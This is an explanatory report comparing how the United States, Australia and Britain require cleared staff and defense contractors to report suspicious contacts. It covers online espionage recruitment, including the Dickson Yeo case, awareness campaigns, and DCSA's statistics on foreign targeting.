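Contractors may not base reports of adverse information on rumor or innuendo, and the reporting section defines neither word. An FSO who hears third-hand that an engineer has gambling debts should find someone with direct knowledge or drop the matter. Because the ban is in the paragraph on adverse information, an FSO can still pass on a secondhand account of a stranger's odd questions. If the radar engineer reveals two undeclared payments when she reports her client, her account of the client is a suspicious contact report, but her account of the payments may be adverse information, which needs firmer support.

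A colleague who supplies such information can sometimes stay anonymous to the person under suspicion. Contractors must mark information submitted in confidence, and the Privacy Act lets the government withhold the identity of a source to whom it expressly promised confidentiality.

Employees cannot easily sue the company either. The regulation relies on a case brought by Leo Becker and James Taglia, who worked for the defense manufacturer Philco. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Becker v. Philco Corporation* (1967), the order declining to hear their appeal, they alleged that Philco had sent the Defense Department false and malicious statements about them, and that they lost their clearances and consequently their jobs. In 1964 a federal court in Virginia dismissed the suit without a trial because it found Philco's report absolutely privileged. An absolute privilege defeats a defamation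 claim even if the statement was false and the speaker knew it. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in its own *Becker v. Philco Corporation* (1967).

Chief Justice Earl Warren dissented from the refusal to hear the case, which he thought affected "the rights of millions of workers to vindicate their reputations". He also thought the appeals court had relied without justification on *Barr v. Matteo*, a 1959 decision that shielded federal officials from defamation suits. Philco was a private employer, though it was doing what its government contract required. The privilege does have a sound purpose, because a company that could be sued for making required reports about its employees would have a strong reason to report as little as possible.

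The regulation's version of the rule protects only what a contractor tells a federal agency, and only if the regulation or a contract required the communication. It does not mention gossip to another employer, what one employee tells the FSO about another, or a recruiter who says that an SCR defamed him. The only legal claim it mentions is defamation. An employee might argue that a report based on rumor has no protection, because the regulation forbids such reports and so cannot have required them. That argument would be hard to win after *Becker*, in which Philco prevailed despite an allegation of malice. Without a defamation suit, an employee harmed by gossip has to contest the clearance decision, and the reporting section provides no remedy against a company that ignored the ban on reporting rumors.

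### Discipline

Contractors must have policies for disciplining employees who break the regulation's requirements, including those on reporting. They must also track violations by cleared staff, to find patterns of carelessness or a possible insider threat, and apply a "graduated scale" of penalties for security violations and for negligence with classified information. It might start with a warning and retraining and end with dismissal. DCSA may suggest examples, but each company writes its own scale.

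When a company can identify the person responsible for a violation, its final report to DCSA must state what action the company took. The report must also say whether the person deliberately disregarded the rules, handled classified material negligently, or showed a recent or recurring pattern of poor judgment.

The reporting section makes no allowance for people who come forward on their own. If the engineer waits until the third request and then admits that her second paper contained something classified, her admission starts the process that may lead to her punishment. A company can treat a prompt admission more leniently in its own scale of penalties. That seems wise, because otherwise the employees with the most important information have the strongest reason to withhold it.

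### Inspections and ratings

DCSA checks compliance during its scheduled security reviews. Its inspectors, called industrial security representatives, judge SEAD 3 reporting by the criteria in the 2021 letter, according to DCSA (2022). Counterintelligence staff support the reviews, so the people who receive a facility's SCRs can also help assess the facility. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counts over 800 security violations documented by DCSA in fiscal year 2025, and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities at contractors' facilities. Both totals cover all kinds of security failings, so neither measures how often companies failed to report suspicious contacts.

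SCRs can affect a facility's standing most plainly when an inspector finds that staff told the FSO about a contact that met the definition and the company never reported it, which violates a federal regulation. The reporting section sets no quota and does not tie a facility's security rating to the number of SCRs it files. DCSA does want more of them, and in January 2026 it urged companies to encourage staff to file "proactively". But the number of SCRs is a poor measure of how well a facility reports, because a company that forwards every stray résumé can file as many as one whose engineers speak up about real approaches. Inspectors learn more by asking a few engineers what they would do with an odd message and whether they know who the FSO is.

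## Contact reporting in the United Kingdom and Australia

Australia requires all federal government employees to report unusual contacts, whether or not they hold a security clearance. Britain publishes a list of personal changes that vetted staff must declare, but the list does not include contact with a stranger who takes too much interest in their work. The Five Eyes bulletin warned people in Britain, Australia and the United States about the same recruiters, but what employees must do about an approach differs considerably by country.

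### Australia's Contact Reporting Scheme

The Australian Government Contact Reporting Scheme collects reports of possible espionage from across the government for the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service. In September 2019 a journalist asked Australia's Department of Defence which contacts had to be reported. According to emails the department later released, all government employees must report contacts that are "suspicious, ongoing, unusual, or persistent" (SOUP). According to an internal background note, the duty also applies to the armed forces, and to contractors, consultants and outsourced service providers who work for the department, at home and abroad.

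Australia's test covers contacts that are suspicious, ongoing, unusual or persistent. An employee might report a suspicious or unusual contact after a single meeting. "Ongoing" and "persistent" describe repetition, so an employee can have a duty to report a pleasant acquaintance who has done nothing odd apart from making repeated contact. This suits cases where recruiters build relationships slowly, but it also makes the test very broad. Read literally, "ongoing" covers a purchasing officer's weekly call to a supplier in Singapore.

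The Australian state of Victoria has its own rules for state officials. The Victorian Government's *Protocol for reporting suspicious contacts* exempts official meetings if somebody keeps a formal record of the topics discussed. Officials should report anyone, foreign or not, who seeks social contact outside such meetings, for example by inviting them to a function, a language class or a friendship society. This is a sensible way to narrow the reporting requirement, because a recruiter must sooner or later meet the target without a formal record.

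Victorian officials should report who started the contact and how, what the other person was interested in, and any plans to meet again. They should do so even if they disclosed no information. The state assesses the details and passes them to ASIO and Victoria Police where appropriate.

The Department of Defence's background note traced the national duty to the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the security rules for Australian government bodies, which the government now reissues every year. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Annual Release* (2026), the current version dates from 1 July 2026. It sets out what government entities must do, and Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*, a law firm's note on the 2025 version, describes the requirements as mandatory for most departments and agencies. The 2026 release includes training on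 countering foreign interference. The Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Guidelines 2026* (2026) are optional, and agencies don't have to report whether they follow them.

The framework is therefore public, but each department writes the working rules for its own staff. The foreign ministry's draft reply to the same journalist used slightly different wording, "suspicious, unusual or persistent/ongoing", and described the duty as part of the ministry's own contact reporting policy.

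### Australian clearance holders and defense companies

Clearance holders must also report to the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA). On its page *Reporting changes*, AGSVA tells them to declare "suspicious, unusual, persistent, regular or ongoing contact with foreign nationals" through an online system called myClearance. Unlike the scheme, which applies regardless of nationality, this requirement covers only contact with foreign nationals. It also adds the word "regular", which would cover a weekly tennis partner from New Zealand. Clearance holders use the same form to report suspicious approaches and to disclose ongoing relationships.

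The rest of the list covers more of private life than SEAD 3 does. Clearance holders must report relatives living abroad, changes in share-housing, involvement with any group or society, and major changes of religion, such as from Christianity to Buddhism. They must also report political beliefs that lead them to actively support a cause, but not a change in how they vote.

Companies that work for Australia's Department of Defence join the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP), the rough counterpart of the American contractor program. Under the department's *Requirements of a DISP Member* (2026), a member must report a security incident within 24 hours of its happening or becoming known, and enter it in a security register. The department's web page for members, *Make security report*, counts suspicious or unusual contacts and approaches as incidents. The employee tells the company's security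 officer, who files the report. If no security officer is available, the employee can email the department's incident center. American contractors have no fixed deadline for reporting a suspicious contact.

Members must also tell the department about changes in the company's foreign ties, including joint ventures, significant business dealings with foreign entities and the engagement of foreign nationals. The department also expects them to include incident reporting in their suppliers' contracts. A small machine shop with no cleared staff can therefore have to report an incident to its customer, which must then pass the report on.

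The detailed rules are in the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework* (2024). One of its better features is a debriefing for people returning from overseas travel. The security officer asks whether anyone took excessive interest in the traveler's job, offered to buy their belongings, asked them to carry a package, invited them anywhere or proposed staying in touch. The framework describes this as "a discussion not an interrogation". When asked, travelers may well mention a friendly tour guide they would never have filed a report about.

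Defense staff who depart from the framework can be disciplined for serious errors of judgment. Contractors who ignore it may be in breach of contract, but only if their contract requires compliance. The authoritative text is available only on an internal defense network. Program members can read the full framework online, but the Department of Defence told other businesses in 2025 that they would need to make a business case to see it. An uncleared company may therefore have trouble finding out exactly what the department means by a reportable contact.

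A company outside the government's rules can still report voluntarily to ASIO through NITRO (Notifiable Incidents, Threats or Reportable Observations), an online portal for businesses and research institutions. People with concerns about espionage, sabotage or foreign interference should first go to their security manager. If they have none, or the concern remains unresolved, they can report directly to ASIO. ASIO has also promoted the portal to defense industry staff through a campaign called Prying Minds, as ONI's *ASIO launches Prying Mind Campaign* describes.

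### What vetted staff report in Britain

United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV) carries out most British clearance checks. The common levels are the Counter-Terrorist Check, the Security Check (SC), which people usually need for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV), which they need for regular access to top-secret material. UKSV's *Change of Personal Circumstances*, last updated in May 2025, lists what people at these levels must report:

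- a change of name or nationality
- a new partner, or a divorce
- arrests, cautions, convictions and similar dealings with the police
- a significant change in finances, for SC and DV holders
- a new lodger, housemate, au pair or live-in domestic worker, for DV holders

UKSV defines a partner as a spouse, a cohabiting partner, or anyone with whom the clearance holder has an enduring sexual or romantic relationship or sees a committed future. The partner's nationality makes no difference. A Foreign Office official with DV clearance must report a new British housemate, while an American with a Top Secret clearance must report a roommate who is not a romantic partner only if the roommate is foreign.

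No item on the list covers foreign friends or suspicious approaches. UKSV states a general responsibility to report any change in personal circumstances that could affect a clearance, and a close friendship with a foreign official might qualify. But the examples all concern the employee's own household, record or money, and do not readily extend to a stranger's questions.

Individual departments and employers appear to set their own instructions on reporting approaches, so the public generally cannot read them. The staff guidance in the UK Government's *Maintaining Security Clearances* (2015) tells clearance holders to follow "local security arrangements" and to report changes to a line manager, personnel security team or security controller. A companion note for departments, the UK Government's *Maintaining Security Clearances* (2015), says line managers should brief vetted staff on the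 requirements of their particular roles. Two people with Developed Vetting clearance in different ministries may therefore be told different things about when to report a conversation with a foreign diplomat, and outsiders cannot check whether this happens.

In the United Kingdom, security follow-up after vetting is called *aftercare*. UKSV's *DBS national security vetting aftercare information* (2015) describes its purpose as investigating any security concerns about a clearance holder between normal reviews. Aftercare relies on change-of-circumstances reports and a security appraisal form, which the 2015 guidance required DV holders and some SC holders to complete every year.

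### British defense suppliers and the National Protective Security Authority

A British supplier's security controller does much the same job as an American FSO. The Ministry of Defence's *Ongoing Personnel Security Requirements for Defence Contractors* (2022) tells controllers to watch for circumstances that could expose vetted staff to pressure or make them unreliable, and to have a manager send UKSV an Aftercare Incident Report where needed. The ministry's examples include unexplained money, compulsive gambling, misuse of company computers and illnesses that can cause sudden unconsciousness. The list again omits foreign contacts, but the ministry calls it incomplete and requires companies to consult its advisers or UKSV when in doubt.

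An Aftercare Incident Report is mostly a co-worker report. The company must send one if the matter is serious, its significance is still unclear, or the ministry asks for it. A controller who receives an allegation should first check that it is not mistaken or malicious. The only similar safeguard for American contractors is a ban on reporting rumors.

The ministry treats companies that report rather well. UKSV normally acknowledges a report within seven working days, and the ministry explains that "no-action" is by far the most likely reply and that an early report can provide a baseline if the problem gets worse. Contractors in the United States, by contrast, can wait indefinitely to hear what became of a report. However, a British company that fails to report concerns may lose the ability to sponsor clearances, and could then lose much of its defense work.

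Approaches to employees fit better in a separate reporting channel. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industry Warning, Advisory and Reporting Point (WARP) and security incident reporting*, every government contractor that processes the ministry's information must report security incidents to the WARP, including any attempt, successful or not, to undermine the security of defense personnel. The ministry's examples are hostile reconnaissance and someone trying to enter a site with false identity documents. A recruitment attempt surely counts, but the ministry does not define when an odd conversation becomes one. The duty depends on handling the ministry's information, with no stated clearance requirement, so it can apply to firms with no vetted staff.

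The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is part of MI5, the British domestic security service. It replaced the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure in 2023. It advises businesses, universities and government on physical and personnel security, including how to recognize approaches from foreign states. It does not issue clearances or regulate defense suppliers, so a company that ignores its advice breaks no vetting rule. Because its advice is public and most of the departmental instructions are not, an employee at an ordinary technology company may find it easier to learn what a suspicious approach looks like than what a civil servant must do about one.

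### The three countries compared

The table sets the American rules for clearance holders and cleared contractors beside the Australian and British ones.

| | United States | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Suspected intelligence contact, attempts to elicit information, close foreign ties | Contact that is suspicious, ongoing, unusual or persistent | Listed personal changes; for defense suppliers, also attempts to undermine security |
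| Does nationality matter? | For relationships, but not for elicitation | Not under the government scheme; AGSVA's item on contacts covers foreign nationals | Not for the published items on partners and housemates |
| Who must report | Clearance holders and cleared contractors | Federal employees, contractors working for the Department of Defence, and DISP members | Vetted staff, and contractors that process Ministry of Defence information |
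| Penalty for silence | Up to loss of the clearance | Possible discipline for defense staff, or breach of contract | Supplier may lose the right to sponsor clearances; UKSV's list states no penalty for individuals |
| Can uncleared companies report? | Yes, to the FBI | Yes, through ASIO's portal | Yes, to MI5; those processing the ministry's information must report incidents to it |

The Australian and American rules differ most in who has to report. A payroll clerk without a clearance in an Australian ministry must report a persistent stranger, but the American rules would not normally apply to such a clerk. The drawback of the Australian rule is that it requires a very large number of employees to apply a vague test.

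The American rules are the clearest about the penalties an individual faces. Australia's published penalties come from general rules on security and contracts, and British clearance holders can find out what they must declare but not what happens if they don't. Severity is hard to compare, since losing the right to sponsor clearances may hurt a British supplier more than a bad inspection hurts an American company.

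It is not known whether the broad Australian test catches more recruiters than the American one. The journalist who wrote in 2019 also asked how many contact reports staff had filed in 2010, in 2018 and so far in 2019. The Department of Defence declined to discuss figures, partly on the ground that it does not own the scheme. The foreign ministry, in a draft reply, described them as sensitive and not for public release.

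### Two lunches with a diplomat

Suppose an engineer at a defense supplier is cleared for secret material. At an industry reception she meets a foreign trade attaché, who invites her to lunch. They talk about sailing, and he pays. Three weeks later he invites her again. He has not asked about her work, and her company has no business with his embassy.

In the United States she might have nothing to report after the first lunch. She knows his name and nationality, but she has told him nothing private and has formed no close bond. She would have to report the contact if she suspected that he worked for an intelligence service, and intelligence officers often pose as diplomats. The second invitation makes the contact recurring, so if she has told him anything private, she must file a relationship disclosure. Her FSO should also ask why a diplomat is seeking out a radar engineer. Two invitations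 with no business purpose arguably suggest an attempt to exploit her, and the contractor rule then requires the company to send DCSA a suspicious contact report.

The Australian engineer has an easier decision, because by the second invitation the contact is plainly ongoing and she doesn't need to work out who he is. She tells her security officer, who must report to the Department of Defence within 24 hours if the contact counts as an incident, and she declares the contact to AGSVA through myClearance. The first lunch is less clear, because she would have to report it only if she considered it suspicious or unusual. If he had asked her opinion of a new radar, she could have checked *Protect Your Research* (2023), an Australian booklet for academics, which lists unsolicited requests for expert opinion, including from foreign diplomats, among suspicious approaches. A Victorian state official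 would have had to report the first invitation. If the department's 24-hour deadline runs from the first lunch, a report after the second is three weeks late.

In Britain, UKSV's list does not cover either lunch. Her company's own security instructions may well require her to tell the security controller, and she should do so anyway. The controller then has two ways to report the lunches, neither of them well suited to the case. An Aftercare Incident Report goes into the system for concerns about staff, so it could make her look like a security concern when she has only been invited out. The Ministry of Defence's incident channel is better suited to reporting an approach, but the controller would have to argue that two pleasant lunches amount to an attempt to undermine her security. Asking the ministry's advisers first is probably the best course. She would have to tell UKSV if the attaché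 later became her partner, but he would already have had months in which to ask her about the radar.

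## Approaches through professional networking sites

Most American reporting rules depend on facts about the other person. Those facts are clear for a trade attaché met at lunch, but a recruiter who writes through LinkedIn, a career networking site, may have invented their name, nationality and employer. The rules on elicitation apply whoever the other person is, but a recruiter's first message rarely asks for any information.

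An approach through a networking site also looks like ordinary business. In November 2025 MI5 warned the British Parliament about a LinkedIn profile in the name of Amanda Qiu. According to *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’*, a newspaper report, she appeared as chief executive of BP-YR Executive Search, who "connected visionary companies with world-class talent", wording similar to that of many genuine recruiters.

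### How an online approach develops

Some recruiters search profiles and write to people who look useful, while others post a job and wait for applicants. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* (2026) describes a shift toward job advertisements and puts their number in the thousands, though the Five Eyes bulletin gives no count. Because the applicant makes the first contact, even an alert employee may not think of it as an approach.

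The advertisements seek analysts in fields such as risk, geopolitics and defense. An interviewer may ask about contacts in government or, if the applicant is in the military, about the unit's activities, home base or ship. The recruiter then requests a trial report, pays for it and asks for more privileged information. Legitimate work can look similar at every step, since consultancies commission trial pieces and keep clients' names confidential, and many honest freelancers are paid through PayPal or Wise.

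The Canadian edition of the Five Eyes bulletin lists signs that should make an applicant hesitate:

- a senior job title beside a very young face
- an "expert" post that asks for little experience
- a company with no street address, or a website full of broken links
- payment from an account with no clear connection to the company
- higher pay for "non-public information"

Only the last is strong evidence by itself, because the others also fit a badly run small business. According to the Canadian advice, recruiters may also conceal whom they work for so that the target can plausibly deny knowing. This deniability benefits both sides once the recruiter has paid the target.

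A paper based on public sources can be useful to an intelligence service, even though its writer may believe it gives away nothing secret. Dan Jarvis, Britain's security minister, told the House of Commons that China has a low threshold for what it considers valuable and assembles small pieces of information into a wider picture, according to Hansard's *China Espionage* (2025). The paper also shows the service how well the writer knows the subject and how readily they accept payment.

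### The method from the recruiter's side

American prosecutors have charged several people whom recruiters first contacted online, including the former CIA officer Kevin Mallory. Another defendant, Jun Wei Yeo, also known as Dickson Yeo, was a recruiter. He and the prosecutors agreed on the facts in the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense* (2020).

Yeo, a Singaporean, was studying for a doctorate in public policy when he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015. People who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks then offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence officers. He refused one officer's request to sign a contract with the Chinese army but kept working for that officer and others. He later used the same method on Americans, paying them to write reports.

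The officers wanted Yeo to give them non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt", first about Southeast Asia and later about the United States. One of them asked for material on the US Commerce Department, artificial intelligence and the trade war. Several times, all of Yeo's contacts gave him the same assignment, and he guessed that a central office in Beijing was sending out the questions. He met one officer about 20 times and another about 25 times. When he flew to China for these meetings, officials regularly took him out of the customs line to conceal his identity.

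In about 2018 an officer told Yeo to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. Yeo gave it the name of a prominent American firm. He later told investigators that he received more than 400 résumés, 90 percent of them from US military and government personnel with clearances, and that he passed the interesting ones to an officer. He also searched a professional networking site, which soon began suggesting more targets. He checked the suggestions almost every day and said it felt "almost like an addiction".

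The officers told Yeo to find out whether people were unhappy at work, had money troubles or children to support, and got on well with him. The statement describes three recruits. One, a civilian on the US Air Force's F-35B program whom Yeo found on the networking site in about 2015, admitted to money troubles. He wrote a report and told Yeo about the geopolitical effects of Japan's purchase of the aircraft.

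The second recruit, an Army officer assigned to the Pentagon, had answered the fake advertisement. Yeo met him several times in the United States, and the officer told him that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatized him. The officer wrote a paper on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and received at least $2,000 from Yeo through his wife's bank account. The third, a State Department employee, was dissatisfied at work and short of money. He wrote about a serving member of the cabinet for $1,000 or $2,000, and worried that he would lose his pension if the department found out.

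Yeo told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia. He lived in the Washington area for about the first half of 2019, where he went to think-tank events and met people from lobbying firms and defense contractors. His handlers told him not to contact them while he was in the United States. One of them gave him a bank card for paying his American contacts and told him to leave his phone and notebooks behind.

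That November, Yeo flew back to ask the Army officer for classified information and tell him who the real client was. Law enforcement officers stopped Yeo at the airport and eventually arrested him. He pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power, and the court sentenced him to 14 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison* (2020).

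Yeo is the only source for the résumé figures. But even if he exaggerated, one advertisement brought in hundreds of applicants who had no reason to suspect anything. Looking up the company would have reassured them, because he had used a real firm's name. To discover the deception, an applicant would have had to call that firm at a number not taken from the advertisement.

The statement mentions no report by any of the three recruits and does not explain why officers were waiting at the airport, so it is unclear whether an employee's report helped to catch Yeo. SEAD 3's rule on elicitation did not clearly apply to the Army officer when he wrote about Afghanistan, because nobody had yet asked him for classified information. But if he knew that Yeo was Singaporean, their talk about the officer's trauma probably made the acquaintance reportable under the relationship rule. In that case, a routine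 disclosure of the relationship could have alerted his security office before there was any suspicious request to report.

### What the official numbers count

In April 2021 MI5 said that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 UK nationals on LinkedIn over the previous five years, according to BBC News' *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets*. In May 2022 the UK government's press release *New app to counter malicious approaches online* gave the same number for "the last year" alone, and included Facebook as well as LinkedIn. In that release, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, referred to 10,000 approaches rather than 10,000 people and did not mention a period. Most likely, the release's writer misdated the older estimate.

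By October 2023 McCallum was saying that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people in Britain online, according to The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale*. This does not show that approaches doubled, because the first estimate covered all hostile states on one website, while the second covered China on any online channel.

MI5 did not explain in any of these statements how it counted approaches. It can only count those it knows about, so the true totals are probably higher, and better detection could raise the figure without any increase in spying. MI5 also did not say how many people replied, wrote a report for money or told their employer, so its estimates cannot be used to calculate the share of approaches that staff report.

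The November 2025 alert to Parliament gave no total. The Speaker of the Commons, Lindsay Hoyle, called the activity "targeted and widespread" in a letter to lawmakers that SecurityWeek quoted. MI5 named two profiles, Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen, and said that similar recruiters' profiles were also fronts for espionage. The Chinese embassy denied the allegations, according to PBS News' *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (2025).

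Officials described the two profiles differently. According to the newspaper, China's Ministry of State Security controlled them. The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* (2025) says they are believed to be "legitimate headhunters" working for Chinese intelligence officials. A target who checks a genuine headhunter's identity will find nothing wrong.

Australia's best-known figures measure exposure to spies. In July 2025, Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, used the Bob Hawke Prime Ministerial Centre's annual public lecture, *Counting and Countering the Cost of Espionage* (2025), to warn that at least 35,000 people were advertising their access to sensitive information on a single site, which exposed them to spies posing as headhunters, as SBS News reported. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), 7,000 of them mentioned defense work and about 400 said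 they worked on AUKUS, the submarine and technology pact with Britain and the United States.

These figures come from what people wrote about themselves, and neither account explains how ASIO searched the profiles or whether it checked the claims. Some of the 35,000 may have left their jobs or exaggerated their access. Nobody has said how many of them received an approach. Mentioning a clearance also helps people find work, and some of the recruiters who look for it are honest.

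American agencies have mostly described the method without counting cases. A notice posted by the US Army warns that foreign intelligence entities, particularly in China, pose as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks to target current and former government employees. The notice also gives the FBI's contact details, which helps because former employees may have no security officer to tell. According to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, the FBI posted "Applicants beware!" on social media after the Five Eyes bulletin of June 2026.

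### Think Before You Link

Britain's main response has been a publicity campaign called Think Before You Link. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which the NPSA later replaced, designed it with behavioral scientists, and the civil service launched it in April 2021. Its advice is the "four Rs": recognize the profile, realize the potential threat, report to your security manager, and remove the contact from your network. The FBI's *Think before you link*, the American version, uses the same four steps and adds advice to check what your profile reveals about your clearance. In 2022 CPNI added a phone app that helps users judge whether a profile is fake.

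The published results measure the campaign's publicity and do not show whether anyone declined or reported a request. CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021) reports that the campaign reached over 450,000 civil servants, raised monthly visits to its website by 3,630 percent, and drew 85,000 views for a short run of LinkedIn advertisements. NPSA's *Think before you link*, a briefing pack for managers, advises employers to take baseline measurements, run the campaign for 12 weeks, and then examine reporting statistics and hold surveys or focus groups. If any employer has published the results, they have attracted little notice.

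In April 2022, a year after the campaign's launch, outside researchers Mark Button and David Shepherd surveyed 1,000 British professionals who network online, the group the campaign is meant to reach. The University of Portsmouth (2022) reported that 51 percent accepted link requests automatically and 53 percent could not name a state that posts fake profiles. *Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK* (Button, Shepherd and Jung, 2025) reported a later survey of 2,000 professionals, which found that a quarter were ill-prepared because they either did not check requests or accepted risky ones. People who preferred to connect with others like themselves tended to reject profiles that looked like a spy's.

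*Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause of serious security breaches* (University of Portsmouth, 2025) concludes that leaving people to police themselves is not working well, since one in four is unprepared. That conclusion goes further than the survey allows, because there was no comparison group. The campaign might have had no effect, or it might have kept the figure from reaching one in two. The 51 percent from 2022 cannot serve as a baseline because it measures something narrower.

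The campaign is also dated, because its four steps start when a stranger's profile appears on the employee's screen and fit badly when the employee has applied for a job. MI5 now directs job seekers to separate guidance, according to its *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026).

### What the platforms do

LinkedIn stopped 11.6 million fake accounts at registration in the first half of 2021, according to the British government. In the second half it stopped 11.9 million and removed another 4.4 million before any user had reported them, according to *A Growing Goldmine*, a study by the security company Trend Micro. In October 2022 it began showing whether a profile has a verified work email address or phone number. After the June 2026 bulletin, LinkedIn said that fake accounts violate its terms and that it looks for state-sponsored abuse, according to *Китайські шпигуни використовують LinkedIn* (Сизов,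 2026), an article for a Ukrainian news site.

The totals are a poor measure of espionage because they do not separate spies from fraudsters and spammers. A filter at registration is also poorly suited to catching a patient recruiter with one careful profile. Yeo was a real doctoral student, and a real headhunter can verify a work address. Button argues that many platforms still put user numbers ahead of safety. The site that kept suggesting Americans with security clearances to Yeo presumably did the same for every other user with his interests, and blocking fake accounts would not change that.

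### When to report

Reporting every odd request would overwhelm security offices. In the 2025 survey, 77 percent of professionals said that strangers send them connection requests. At that rate, almost 350,000 of the 450,000 civil servants whom CPNI reached would have something to report, most of it worthless. Waiting to report until a contact asks for secrets is worse, because by then Yeo's recruits had taken money and one feared for his pension.

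A reasonable time to report a contact is when someone the employee cannot identify offers her money for work that draws on her cleared job. The radar engineer reached that point with the first message, which offered $400 for a paper on radar. If she had answered an advertisement instead, she would have reached it when she was asked for a trial report.

| What happens | Innocent explanation | What a cleared employee should do |
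|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks to connect | Most users get such requests | Ignore it, unless the profile shows several warning signs |
| A recruiter describes a job in her field | Ordinary headhunting | Contact the firm through details found independently |
| An unnamed client will pay for a report in her field | Consultancies protect clients | Report before writing anything |
| Money arrives from a stranger's account | The firm outsources payments | Report at once, including any earlier work |
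| The client wants non-public information | Almost none | Stop replying and report at once |

A move to an encrypted messaging app is weaker evidence of a suspicious approach, because honest recruiters use these apps too, but employees should copy the messages and the profile when it happens. They should do this before removing the contact or complaining to the platform, since either step could make the evidence inaccessible.

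An engineer who answers a job advertisement and then reports a suspicious interview to her FSO also reveals that she is looking for another job. She can avoid this by reporting directly to DCSA's counterintelligence representative or to the FBI. An employer that wants to hear from her first would do well to promise that her manager won't find out.

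## What contractors' reports show about foreign targeting

If the radar engineer reports her $400 consulting offer, DCSA may count it in *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, its tally of foreign attempts to get contractors' secrets. As of early December 2026, the newest edition appears to be the one published on 28 January 2026, which covers fiscal 2024, the year that ended in September 2024.

According to DCSA, East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 43 percent of incidents. The most common methods were using résumés (28 percent), exploiting experts, for example through paid consulting (21 percent), and exploiting business dealings such as partnerships (16 percent). Email was the channel in 32 percent of incidents.

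These percentages are shares of what contractors' staff noticed and reported and DCSA's analysts then found credible, so they do not measure what foreign governments do.

### From a report to a counted incident

DCSA screens contractors' reports before it counts them. The fullest public account of the screening is in the Defense Security Service's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* (2017), which covers fiscal 2016. Analysts put each report into one of three groups:

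- *Suspicious*: there was at least an even chance that someone had tried to get unauthorized access to sensitive or classified information, or to compromise a cleared employee.
- *Unsubstantiated*: such an attempt was unlikely, but the agency kept the report in case later information or similar reports gave it meaning.
- *No value*: the report had only a remote bearing on counterintelligence, and the agency did not keep it.

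The published analysis used the suspicious reports and a selection of the unsubstantiated ones. The agency often uses "suspicious contact report" only for reports that pass this screening, while contractors use it for everything they send. The agency also uses "incident", which is clearer.

The threshold for counting a report as a foreign targeting attempt has since risen. In DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* for fiscal 2018, an even chance was still enough, and 6,026 of nearly 50,000 reports qualified. By fiscal 2021, covered in DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* (2022), an attempt had to be at least likely, so a report that counted in fiscal 2018 might not have counted three years later.

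Analysts express probability in words, from "remote" to "almost certainly", and "likely" means a better than even chance. In 2017 the agency explained that precise numbers would imply more rigor than it intended. It rated its confidence separately, as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence. An analyst might judge that the engineer's offer is likely to be foreign collection but have low confidence because the only evidence is one email. Finding the sender's payment account in another case could raise that confidence.

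The yearly percentages do not reflect any of this, because they count a borderline incident as much as a near-certain one. For the 2017 edition, however, analysts rated each incident's threat from low to critical, based on the actor, the action and the technology, and ranked regions and methods by their total scores. South and Central Asia produced 16 percent of reports but 13 percent of the threat score. Attempts to buy or otherwise acquire technology ranked fourth by number of reports and first by threat. The editions for fiscal 2018 and 2021 ranked by number of reports, so many minor incidents can push a region or method up the list.

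### How DCSA codes an incident

Analysts classify each incident by region, targeted technology, method of operation, method of contact and the collector's affiliation. They would probably record the offer to the engineer as exploitation of experts, by email, aimed at radars. The collector's affiliation would be commercial if the consulting firm was real, or unknown if nobody could trace the client.

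The region is harder to establish. If the client says he is a retired officer in Ohio and analysts believe him, they assign the incident to the Western Hemisphere, because DCSA's list for that region includes the United States. DCSA warns that people there may act as conduits for sanctioned countries. The source of a cyber incident is even harder to identify. In fiscal 2018, the agency could not confidently link 75 percent of cyber incidents to a specific actor.

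The regions are also broad. East Asia and the Pacific includes Japan, Australia and New Zealand as well as China and North Korea, and the Near East includes both Iran and Israel. The 43 percent therefore covers more than China, though China may well account for most of it. The fiscal 2018 edition discusses Chinese technology transfer at length but gives no count of Chinese incidents.

### Shares across the editions

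DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* (2020), a briefing on fiscal 2019, adds another year for comparison. The 2024 figures in the table come from DCSA's announcement of the newest edition. A dash means that the source for that year does not give the figure in comparable form.

| Share of incidents, by fiscal year | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and the Pacific | 37% | 40% | 40% | 38% | 43% |
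| Near East | 22% | 13% | 16% | 23% | – |
| Résumé submission | – | 15% | 19% | 33% | 28% |
| Exploitation of experts | – | 10% at most | 10% at most | 17% at most | 21% |
| Exploitation of business dealings | – | 10% | 22% | – | 16% |
| Email as the channel | – | 41% | 25% | – | 32% |

The briefing gives the Near East figure for 2019 as 16 percent on its summary slide and 14 percent on its regional slide. It also reports a 28 percent rise in Near East incidents over 2018, which is consistent with the 16 percent figure.

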